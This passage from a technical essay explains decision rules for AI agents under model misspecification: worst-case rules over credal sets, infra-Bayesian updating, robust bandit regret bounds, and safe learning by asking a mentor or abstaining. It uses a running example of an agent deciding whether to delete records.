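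They also prove that certainty-independence would force an agent to be neutral towards misspecification, so they replace it with a weaker axiom. In the table, at λ = 40, the agent with a reference probability of 0.01 values asking at 6 and acting at 5.76, so it prefers to ask. Mixing each option with a 90% chance of getting 0 cuts all the stakes to a tenth. Acting is then worth 0.89 and asking 0.6, so the preference reverses. Certainty-independence does not allow this reversal, because both options were mixed with the same constant option, getting 0 for certain. But it seems sensible for an agent to worry more about errors in its model when more depends on them.

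Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give the agent two rankings. The first represents its judgement and places one option above another only if the robust value is at least as high around every model in Q, which leaves many pairs unranked. The second guides its behaviour and ranks the remaining pairs cautiously, so that it is complete. This helps reconcile the two kinds of rule, because an agent can be undecided about which option is better and still have a policy for what to do.

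The protection fails when relative entropy measures the distance and the reference model gives N zero probability. Any distribution that gives N a positive probability then carries an infinite penalty, so the agent values acting at 10 for every λ and deletes the records, however strongly it guards against misspecification. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' general criterion also allows distances that stay finite. With a penalty of 250 times the squared difference in P(N), and a model that gives N zero probability, the agent would value acting at 0 and partly acting at 5, and it would ask. No choice of distance helps if the agent's description of the world leaves out a court order, because the opponent can't make an event more probable when the description doesn't include it.

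### Wide sets and lost opportunities

Jon Williamson objects that imprecise credences lead to paralysis, because an agent cannot rank options whose ranges of expected utility overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that credal sets are used partly to represent such incomparability, so it is not a fault in the theory. That is a fair defence of imprecise credences, but the agent still has to choose an option.

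The worst-case rule avoids indecision but can still prevent the agent from acting. If P(N) could be anything from 0 to 1, the lower expectation of acting is −90. The agent would ask even if a successful deletion were worth a million points, and it would decline if nobody were available to answer. Because of belief inertia, evidence would not change this.

An even wider set can make the rule rate every option equally. Suppose the server might fail and destroy the records whatever the agent does, losing 90 points, and the set contains every distribution over copies, live records and server failure. Acting, partly acting and asking then all have a lower expectation of −90. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, similarly argue that a theory may offer little useful guidance if it allows too many ways for a model to be wrong.

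Narrower sets avoid these extremes, but then much depends on where the set ends. Under the worst-case rule, the records agent asks if the upper probability of N is 0.041 and deletes if it is 0.039, whatever the rest of the range is. Critics of precise credences object that a decision can depend on an arbitrary number, and the same objection applies to this endpoint.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) derives its sets from data. The method keeps every distribution that makes the data at least α times as probable as the best-fitting one does, where α is a plausibility level. If all 24 systems seen so far were copies, a live rate of r passes this test when (1 − r)^24 is at least α. With α at 0.5, the upper probability of a live system is 0.028, and the worst-case agent deletes the records. With α at 0.1, it is 0.091, and the agent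 asks. The decision therefore still depends on an arbitrary choice, now of α instead of the endpoint.

Their method handles novelty usefully by weighting each training case by its similarity to the new one, so an unfamiliar case has less evidence behind it and gets a wider set. If the 24 systems resembled the new one so little that they counted as only 2, the upper probability at α = 0.5 would be 0.29, and the agent would ask. Löhr and colleagues report that the method avoided catastrophic decisions in classification, under distribution shift and in reinforcement learning, with little loss in expected performance. But it can widen the set only for differences that the network represents, so a live system that looks just like the training copies would get a narrow set.

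The worst-case rule can also make an agent refuse good risks. Suppose a successful deletion were worth 40 points instead of 10. Acting would then have an expected utility between 1 and 38.7, against 6 for asking, and the worst-case agent would still ask. An agent using minimax regret would act, since acting is at most 5 points worse than asking and could be 32.7 points better. In the original table, asking gives up at most 3 points of expected utility, so the worst-case rule does little harm there. How much harm it does depends on whether the agent has a good safe option, and many agents won't have one.

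### Caution with a single probability

Before adopting any of these rules, developers could try making a precise agent more careful, for example by giving it a cautious prior. With P(N) = 0.1, acting has an expected utility of 0 and the agent asks, just as the worst-case agent does. It also learns from evidence without dilation or inertia, never pays to avoid information, and cannot refuse both of Elga's bets. The developers may have good grounds for such a prior, since they know they used copies because live records were dangerous to practise on. But no single prior can match the worst-case agent's caution on every bet. If offered only one of Elga's bets, the worst-case agent will refuse it, whichever one it is, and no precise credence would lead an agent to refuse A in one case and B in the other.

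Developers could instead make the agent's utility function risk-averse, so that large losses count for more. This can lead to the same choices as the robust rule. If each option has a definite payoff in each state, ranking options by V is the same as maximising the expected value of −e^(−u/λ) under the reference model. A precise agent with a 0.01 credence in N and this utility function would therefore make all the choices in the table of λ values above. An observer could not tell from those choices whether the agent was allowing for errors in its model or was only averse to large losses.

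Löhr and colleagues discuss another form of risk aversion, which judges an option by the average of its worst outcomes. Suppose the agent looks at the worst tenth. If P(N) is 0.01, the worst tenth for acting consists of a 1% chance of −90 and a 9% chance of 10, which average 0, so the agent asks. This is equivalent to a worst-case rule in which an opponent can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to ten. But if the agent wrongly puts P(N) at 0.0001, the opponent can raise it only to 0.001. Acting then scores 9.9, and the agent deletes the records. Löhr and colleagues use credal sets because risk aversion offers little protection when the distribution is wrong.

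Risk aversion also doesn't address the earlier complaint that a precise agent treats a well-founded credence and a guess alike. Suppose an agent with a credal set follows the worst-case rule. If its estimate of 1% for N comes from an audit of 10,000 similar systems, it can have a narrow range and delete the records. If the 1% is a guess, its range is wide and it asks. A Bayesian may reply that if 1% is the agent's best estimate in both cases, the expected loss from deleting is the same, so the choice should be too.

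## Can an agent learn when none of its hypotheses is the full truth?

The rules for choosing with a credal set take the set as given, but an agent that makes thousands of choices should be able to learn from them. Most guarantees for learning agents require a grain of truth, so they do not cover an agent whose world is more complicated than any of its hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, weakens this requirement. At least one hypothesis still has to be true, but that hypothesis need not describe most of the world.

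### Hypotheses with gaps

On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Kosoy gave the example of a world that consists of an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis is that every second bit is zero. It doesn't constrain the other bits, which might even follow a rule that no program can compute. As a credal set, the hypothesis contains every probability distribution under which every second bit is certain to be zero.

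A Bayesian could average over this set, but the result would be a single distribution that assigns definite probabilities to the unconstrained bits. Kosoy objects that an agent can only use distributions it has enough computing power to work with. A Bayesian agent therefore starts out certain that the world is simple enough for it to compute, even though the real world is too complex for that.

This harms forecasting less than one might expect. A Bayesian agent could treat the unconstrained bits as tosses of a fair coin. As long as every second bit was zero, no observation would refute that hypothesis, and the agent could go on predicting the zeros correctly. Betting is more of a problem. If someone offers to pay $1.10 for a correct guess about an unconstrained bit and charges $1 for a wrong one, an agent using the coin hypothesis values the bet at 5 cents, even if the person offering it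 also chooses the bits.

To deal with agents that act, infra-Bayesianism defines a hypothesis as a rule that assigns a credal set to each policy. (A policy is a complete plan for what to do after anything the agent might observe.) The set contains the probability distributions that the hypothesis allows over everything that happens if the agent follows the policy. The agent also has a prior over hypotheses, as a Bayesian does. To evaluate a policy π, it finds the policy's lower expectation under each hypothesis H and averages the results, using the prior weights w(H):

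V(π) = Σ w(H) × min over P in H(π) of E_P(u).

Suppose the records agent gives most of its weight to the hypothesis that P(N) is between 0.01 and 0.03, under which acting has a lower expectation of 7 and asking is worth 6. It gives the remaining weight, w, to the hypothesis that the server might fail and destroy the records whatever the agent does. Acting and asking both have a lower expectation of −90 under that hypothesis, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and the agent acts. This is better than putting every possibility into a single credal set, where the chance of a server failure made the two options look equally bad.

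The result changes if the second hypothesis instead allows P(N) to be anything from 0 to 1. Acting then has a lower expectation of −90 under that hypothesis, while asking is still worth 6. Overall, acting is worth 7(1 − w) − 90w, or 7 − 97w, so the agent acts only if w is below about 0.01. The agent now needs an exact weight for a hypothesis about N instead of an exact probability for N, and the evidence may not supply that either.

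### Betting against a predictor

A standard example in the infra-Bayesian literature has two yes-or-no questions, A and B, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor called Omega knows the answers and can foresee how the agent would bet on each question. Omega chooses which question to ask. The agent can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline to bet. It wins $1.10 if it is right and loses $1 if it is wrong.

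Consider a Bayesian agent that assumes its own bets have no influence on Omega's choice or on the answers. Once it hears the question, it must give either yes or no a probability of at least 1/2, so it expects to gain at least 5 cents from one of the bets, and it accepts. But the bets it would make on A and B are both right only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega can ask a question that the agent will get wrong. The agent's true expected result per round is

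¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1 = −0.475.

An infra-Bayesian agent can hypothesize that the answers are random while leaving open how Omega chooses between the questions. The credal set then includes the case in which Omega always asks a question the agent will get wrong, if there is one. Any fixed pair of bets has a worst-case expected value of −$0.475 over this set, and declining is worth zero, so the agent declines.

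One objection is that the Bayesian lost money because it had a false model of Omega. If its hypotheses had allowed Omega's question to depend on its bets, it would also have calculated −$0.475 and declined the bet. It wouldn't need to simulate Omega, because "I lose three bets out of four" is a simple hypothesis, and 75 losses in the first 100 bets would favour it over "I lose half my bets" by about 480,000 to 1.

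The objection seems right, so the example does not prove that agents with precise probabilities lose to predictors. The infra-Bayesian agent still has the advantage of declining from the first round, without needing a theory of how Omega chooses or having to notice if Omega changes its method. But if Omega chooses at random, the agent gives up 5 cents a round.

The example also assumes that Omega can predict the agent's random choices. If the agent chooses its bet by tossing a coin whose result Omega cannot predict, it wins half the time whichever question Omega asks. Betting at random is then worth 5 cents even in the worst case, so the infra-Bayesian agent should accept the bet too.

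### How an agent can reverse its own plan

Kosoy and Appel also changed the rule for updating a credal set on evidence. If an agent conditions each member of the set separately and then applies the worst-case rule, it may abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt.

Suppose a company has two servers, A and B. On one, 6% of the batches of records are live, and on the other, every batch is a copy. The records agent doesn't know which server is which. The company tosses a fair coin to decide where the agent will work, and the agent sees the server's name before it chooses what to do. As before, acting is worth 10 on copies and −90 on live records, and asking is worth 6. Acting on the risky server therefore has an expected utility of 4.

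| Plan | If A is the risky server | If B is the risky server | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on either server | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Act on A, ask on B | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Ask on A, act on B | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask on either server | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The best plan is to act on either server, because the overall chance of live records is 3% whichever server is risky. Suppose the coin sends the agent to A. If the agent conditions each distribution in its credal set on this, P(N) ranges from 0 to 0.06. The lower expectation of acting now is then 4, so the agent asks. It would have asked on B for the same reason. The agent therefore gets 6 points instead of 7 under every distribution in its set.

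This is dilation, since a precise probability of 0.03 has spread to a range from 0 to 0.06. The agent would have done better if nobody had told it the server's name. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, the best plan may hedge between possibilities, but an agent that updates in the ordinary way ignores the ones that did not occur. Here, the plan was good because B is safe if A is the risky server, but once the agent is at A, it no longer takes B's safety into account.

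### Enlarging the set

One way to prevent such reversals is to use a larger credal set. Engineers often model a sequence of choices as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In a robust Markov decision process, each pair of state and action has a set of possible distributions instead of a single one. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes this as letting an adversary choose a distribution from the set at every transition.

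Because the adversary chooses separately each time, the overall credal set contains every combination of those choices. Theorists call such a set rectangular. It allows the agent to plan backwards from the end. The value of a state s is

V(s) = max over actions a of min over P in M(s, a) of E_P(r + V(s′)),

where M(s, a) is the set of distributions for that state and action, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Since the agent calculates its best action at each state in the same way before and after it gets there, it has no reason to depart from the plan.

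To make the set in the server example rectangular, we have to add the cases in which both servers are risky and in which neither is. If both are risky, acting on either server is worth only 4, so from the start the agent plans to ask, and it sticks to that plan. The agent is now consistent, but only because it ignores its knowledge that only one server is risky, and it still gets 6 points instead of 7. A rectangular set therefore works better when the dangers at different steps are unrelated.

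### Remembering the other branches

The infra-Bayesian solution keeps the original set and adds information to each member. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out a version for problems with finitely many outcomes. Each member is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is a number called the offset. The pair gives a payoff function f the value

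λE_μ(f) + b,

and the agent evaluates an option by the lowest value that any pair gives it. Before the agent has observed anything, λ is 1 and b is 0, so this is the ordinary lower expectation.

Let L be 1 for the histories that fit a new observation and 0 for the rest, and let g be the payoff from each history. The update is

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

The first part keeps only the probability of histories that fit the observation. The second part takes the expected payoff from histories that the observation ruled out and adds it to the offset.

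In the server example, the agent planned to act on either server and has arrived at A. Half of the probability remains whether A or B is the risky server. If A is risky, acting on B would have been worth 10, so the offset is half of that, or 5. If B is risky, acting on B would have been worth 4, so the offset is 2.

| Option on server A | If A is the risky server | If B is the risky server | Lowest value |
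|---|---|---|---|
| Act | ½ × 4 + 5 = 7 | ½ × 10 + 2 = 7 | 7 |
| Ask first | ½ × 6 + 5 = 8 | ½ × 6 + 2 = 5 | 5 |

The agent acts, as it had planned. The full update also rescales the values so that a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1, but this does not change the ranking of the options. If the agent has only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option, so the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning. Aryal and colleagues checked this in four simulated problems, and their agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

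The update keeps the agent on its existing plan, whether or not that plan is good. If the agent had instead planned to ask on both servers, the offset would be 3 in both cases, and asking on A would beat acting 6 to 5. The agent therefore has to work out its best overall plan first. Kosoy pointed out on AXRP that an agent with an ordinary credal set could also choose a complete policy in advance and follow it.

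The update also makes the agent's state depend on its payoffs as well as its evidence. Two agents that started with the same credal set and saw the same things could end up with different offsets because they wanted different things. This makes the updated set harder to interpret as a description of the world. The update works only for observations the agent could already describe, so it can't guide an agent that learns of court orders for the first time.

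### Environments that respond to the policy

The ruled-out branches also matter when somebody rewards the agent for what it would have done in them. In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $500,000 − $50, or $499,950. An agent that conditions on heads sees only a loss of $100 and refuses, although before the toss it would gladly have committed to paying.

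An infra-Bayesian agent can keep to the policy of paying, because its hypotheses assign outcomes to whole policies and its offset includes the payment it would have received after tails. Whether this makes paying rational depends on whether an agent should still care about a branch it knows did not happen. Developers who deploy an agent in many such situations have a clear reason to want it to pay.

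Kosoy and Appel represent a reliable predictor without modelling how it works. Their hypothesis lets the predictor make any prediction, but gives the agent infinite utility if the prediction is false. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it can ignore false predictions and choose as if the predictor were always right. The method can fail when the predictor acts on its prediction in a way that prevents anyone from testing it. For example, if a predictor leaves a box empty because it expects the agent to misbehave on finding it full, nobody will find out whether the prediction was correct.

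Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box before the agent chooses. In their version, a transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box. If the predictor's accuracy is α, taking only the opaque box has an expected payoff of 10α, and taking both has an expected payoff of 11 − 10α. Taking one box is therefore better when α is above 0.55, and the agent chose correctly above and below that threshold. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The problem also involved no ambiguity, so an agent with precise probabilities would have done equally well if it had compared whole policies.

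### Regret when the truth is only partly described

To prove that an agent learns, we need a standard to judge it by. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a version with partial hypotheses, which later papers call robust bandits. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcomes to every arm, and the learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true. In each round:

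1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. An adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis h* assigns to x.
3. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and gets the reward r(x, y).

The adversary can change its choice from round to round and react to everything that has happened so far. It stands for whatever the true hypothesis leaves out, and there need not be a real opponent. The best reward that somebody who knew h* could guarantee in each round is

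V* = max over x of min over P in h*(x) of E_P[r(x, y)].

The learner's regret over T rounds is the difference between T times this value and its expected total reward:

R_T = T × V* − E[r(x₁, y₁) + … + r(x_T, y_T)].

Suppose the records agent handles a new batch each day, and the true hypothesis is that P(N) is never above 0.02. Acting guarantees an expected utility of at least 8 a day and asking gives 6, so V* is 8. An agent that asks every day for 100 days has a regret of 200. If all the batches are copies, an agent that always acts gets 10 a day, so its regret is −200.

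The standard is fairly weak, since the best fixed choice in hindsight would have earned 10 a day. Appel and Kosoy use it because an agent cannot always meet the stronger standard. For some robust decision processes, regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

An agent that meets the weaker standard still benefits from having more informative hypotheses. Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret for all of them must do about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. If "every batch is a copy" is also among the agent's hypotheses and is true, the agent's score must approach 10 points a day.

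Kosoy gives the example of a city that adjusts its traffic lights every day. The residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and both roads cross a third road at traffic lights. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are fixed but unknown. The split between beach and cinema may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights, so the hypotheses do not specify it.

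Suppose the lights run on a 60-second cycle. A driver meets a red light of r seconds with probability r/60 and then waits r/2 seconds on average, so the expected wait is r²/120 seconds. If the beach road has 20 seconds of red and the cinema road has 40, the expected waits are 3.3 and 13.3 seconds, and the worst case is that everybody goes to the cinema. If both roads have 30 seconds of red, the expected wait is 7.5 seconds wherever people go. The city still has to learn the two averages to decide how much green time to give the third road, but it doesn't have to predict how many people will go to the beach.

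### How fast such an agent can learn

Kosoy proved that for a large class of these problems, regret over T rounds grows no faster than about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so with 100 times as many rounds it is about a tenth as large. Ordinary linear bandits, in which an arm's expected reward is a fixed linear function of its features, have the same rate.

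The proof requires each hypothesis to consist of equations about the average outcome, like the one that fixes the total number of leisure trips. Inequalities are harder to handle. When the hypotheses are inequalities about the expected reward and the learner observes only the reward, regret is often high. The restriction to equations is significant because people often express ignorance as a range, such as a probability between 0.01 and 0.3.

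Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider range of problems, including robust Markov decision processes that the learner faces repeatedly. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, they obtained a regret bound of about H√(S³AT), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million episodes, while √T is 1,000.

Their method for estimating what will happen resembles a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts keep contradicting it. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor's wealth can exceed that total, which limits how long the forecasts can contradict a true hypothesis.

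The market also needs a pessimistic bettor, who profits when forecasts overestimate rewards. Suppose an arm pays 0.8 on average, and the true hypothesis is that it pays at least 0.7. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high, so a learner that relied on it could keep choosing the wrong arm. The pessimistic bettor would make money from such forecasts until the algorithm lowered them.

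Appel and Kosoy's algorithm may take an impractical amount of computation. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives the first efficient algorithm for a class of robust bandits with infinitely many arms. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds. In this class, the arms are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another. Both balls may have many dimensions, and linear equations determine which average outcomes are possible for each arm. The bandits must also meet a technical condition on the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the ball of outcomes.

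The learner keeps a region, initially small, of the combinations of arms and average outcomes it considers possible. It picks the arm with the best worst case inside the region, which is an optimistic choice because the region may not yet include some bad outcomes. It plays that arm for a while and averages the results. If the average falls inside the region, the arm has done about as well as the learner expected. If it falls outside, the learner enlarges the region. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only logarithmically. The learner may never discover some outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, but only ones the adversary never used against it.

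With blocks of a fixed length, this method has regret of about T^(2/3). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved the bound to √T with a version in which the learner ends a block as soon as the results look wrong. No algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require regret of order √T.

Kosoy and Pathak also show that small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes), replacing the ball of arms with a general polytope, or allowing slightly more complicated equations. In all these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. They also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

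These results matter most for agents with a huge number of structured options. With only a few options, as in the records example, standard algorithms for adversarial bandits quickly achieve regret of order √T. But those algorithms learn by trying every option, including deletion. In a regret bound, deleting a set of live records counts as a loss of 100 points that the agent can make up in later rounds, but a company that loses its records may stop using the agent before then.

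### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. In one experiment, each of two arms gave 1 point with a probability that could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4 points per round. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of Bayesian agents whose priors put all their weight on one combination of the extreme probabilities. But a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed ranges would also have chosen the second arm. The experiment also did not show the infra-Bayesian agent learning, since past rewards did not help predict future ones.

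In their "trap bandit", the agent does have to learn which of two arms gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. The world may be safe or risky. In a risky world, the arm that gives points more often is a trap, which sometimes takes away 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm gives points more often, but not to whether the world is risky, so it assumes the worst about that. The Bayesian agents in the table choose whichever arm has the higher expected reward.

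| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. The expected reward of such a pull is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's 0.3. In the median run in mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent therefore pulled the trapped arm once. The Bayesian with the badly wrong prior pulled it about 63 times, roughly as expected for an agent that keeps pulling until the first catastrophe reveals the danger. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent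 draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts on it. With the same wrong prior, the catastrophe rate was still 0.645.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did much worse than the Bayesian. Choosing the worse arm loses 0.4 points in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 wrong choices out of 100. Once the agent works out which arm gives the higher reward, it avoids that arm in case the arm is trapped, so it never collects the evidence that could show the arm is safe.

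A median can hide rare disasters, but the Bayesian agent still does better on average when only 1% of worlds are risky. It loses about 610 points in each of those worlds, which brings its average regret to roughly 7, against about 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent. If we use the medians as rough averages, the infra-Bayesian agent does better than this Bayesian agent once more than about 6% of worlds are risky.

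The experiment is good evidence that the worst-case agent does not depend on a correct prior for the danger, and it measures how much reward the agent loses in safe worlds in exchange for that protection. It is weaker evidence that an agent needs imprecise probabilities, because in mostly risky worlds a Bayesian with an accurate prior did exactly as well. Even an inaccurate prior can be enough. A Bayesian with credence α in a risky world values the higher-reward arm at 0.7 − 10α, which is less than 0.3 when α is above 0.04. A prior of 0.05 would therefore produce much the same caution and much the same loss in safe worlds.

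The experiment also doesn't test whether infra-Bayesianism can cope with a world that no hypothesis fully describes, which is its main promise. Even the Bayesian with the badly wrong prior gave risky worlds a probability of 0.01, so its prior had a grain of truth. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the trap because its designers had included trapped arms among its hypotheses. Without those hypotheses, its worst case would have been a safe world, and it would have kept pulling the arm with the higher reward.

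## When should an agent ask for help or decline to act?

If an agent has no warning of a trap, learning by trial and error can fail completely. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a state that always gives 0. The agent can't leave either state, and nothing indicates which action leads where.

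Suppose the agent picks the first action with probability q. If that action leads to Hell, the agent loses a share q of the available reward on average. If the second action leads to Hell, it loses a share 1 − q on average. One of these shares is at least a half, so no way of choosing guarantees a good result. Running for longer doesn't help, because the agent learns which action was wrong only by taking it.

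Most learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, for example because somebody resets the environment after each attempt. Another approach compares the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current situation. By that standard, an agent trapped in a disastrous situation is performing perfectly if no other action would earn it more. Neither approach is much help to a company whose records are permanently lost. An agent that has to be safe from the start needs some way to learn about actions other than by trying them.

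### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current state. The agent's regret is how much less reward it earns than the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. They prove that both the regret and the number of requests can grow more slowly than the number of steps. Over a long enough run, the agent therefore does almost as well as the mentor and rarely needs to ask.

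The proof depends on an assumption they call local generalization, which is that the mentor's advice in one state remains nearly as good in similar states. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids a catastrophe in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For some constant L and any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

At each step the agent does the following:

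1. An ordinary learning algorithm, trained on the mentor's earlier answers, proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its stored cases for the most similar state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is within a distance ε, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks, copies the mentor and stores the new case.

It also asks at random now and then, to keep training the learning algorithm.

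If the agent takes a wrong action that the algorithm proposed, the mentor has already chosen the same action in a state no more than ε away, so the mistake adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe. For example, suppose L is 1 and states differ in only one dimension. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a run of 10,000 steps has an ε of 0.01 and about 10 wrong proposals, which add at most 0.1 to the total risk. A run of 100 million steps has an ε of 0.0001 and about 100 wrong proposals, which add at most 0.01. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls from about 10% to 1% between the two runs.

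With more dimensions, the agent needs many more stored cases to have one near every state. For n dimensions and T steps, the bounds on regret and requests for help grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten dimensions and a million steps, this expression is about 530,000, so the theorem would allow the agent to ask for help on more than half the steps.

The agent starts with no knowledge of how its environment works, but it must know a sufficiently simple class of policies that contains the mentor's. The proof therefore still relies on a form of realizability, applied to the mentor instead of the environment. The proof also requires the agent to measure the distance to its stored cases exactly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly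 treat the two as similar.

The records agent could make the same mistake. If it judges similarity by file names and formats but not by whether anyone uses the files, a live system may seem almost identical to a stored copy. Because the mentor said to delete the copy, the agent would then delete the live records without asking. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper from the same project, proves that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without one, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

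The mentor's quality also matters, because the agent is only guaranteed results close to the mentor's. Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can do better than an imperfect mentor and approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Plaut and colleagues point out that this proof covers only finitely many states and hypotheses.

One answer may cover many later cases, which makes asking more valuable than in the records table. Suppose the company sends the agent 100 batches from one server and would notice any damage only after the last. If the agent deletes them all without asking, its expected utility is 1,000 − 10,000p, where p is its credence that the server is live. If it asks about the first batch, then deletes the rest if they are copies and declines if they are live, its expected utility is 996 − 990p. Asking is therefore better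 when p is above about 0.0004, compared with 0.04 for a single batch.

### Declining without a mentor

Sometimes an agent has nobody to ask for help. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either follow a policy it learned in training or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but could lose any amount. The agent sees the reward only if it follows the policy, so it learns nothing from abstaining.

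Liaw and Plaut represent each input as a point in space, with fully familiar inputs at the origin, where the policy earns a positive reward. They replace the mentor with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how quickly the reward can change. If r(x) is the reward for following the policy on input x, then

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

An input slightly different from the familiar ones can therefore be only slightly worse. An agent that knows L can work out how much it might lose by experimenting at a given distance from familiar inputs.

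The algorithm sets a trusted radius of ln T around the origin, where T is the number of steps in the run, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region inside into small cubes and follows the policy in each cube until the results there show, with high confidence, that the policy does harm. It then abstains in that cube for the rest of the run. The trusted radius is about 6.9 for a run of 1,000 steps and 13.8 for a million, and it stays fixed during a run.

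Suppose we rescale the records table so that deleting copies earns 1 and deleting live records loses 9. If L is 1, a live system must be at least 10 units away from the copies. If it is exactly 10 units away, the agent would never touch it in a run of 1,000 steps. In a run of a million steps, the live system would be inside the trusted region, and the agent would delete live records until it had enough evidence to stop. This is reasonable by the standard of regret, since a million steps give the agent plenty of time to make up the loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T, but the company might consider the loss of live records irreparable however long the run.

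The proof also assumes that inputs are independent and identically distributed, meaning each is a separate draw from the same unknown distribution. Under any fixed distribution, the share of inputs beyond ln T shrinks as T grows, so the agent abstains less often. This decline can be slow. If the chance of an input beyond distance r is 1/r, the agent abstains on about 7% of inputs in a run of a million steps and about 5% in a run of a billion.

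No algorithm can do well if all the inputs are very far away. Liaw and Plaut consider inputs at distance T and two possible worlds. The policy always earns 1 in the first world, but its reward falls steadily with distance in the second. An agent that never follows the policy loses T points in the first world, while an agent that follows it even once loses LT − 1 points in the second. This is close to the original Heaven or Hell problem, and the Lipschitz condition doesn't help because it allows such a large drop over that distance.

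### Preparing for the worst plausible model

The previous two methods need a measure of similarity. An agent can do without one if it has a prior over complete models of the world and considers every model that the evidence has not made too improbable. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that ranks its models by current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then applies the worst-case rule to that set. If β is 0.95, for example, the models it ignores have a combined probability of less than 5%.

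An agent this pessimistic would explore very little, so it also has a mentor. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's value in that world exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero.

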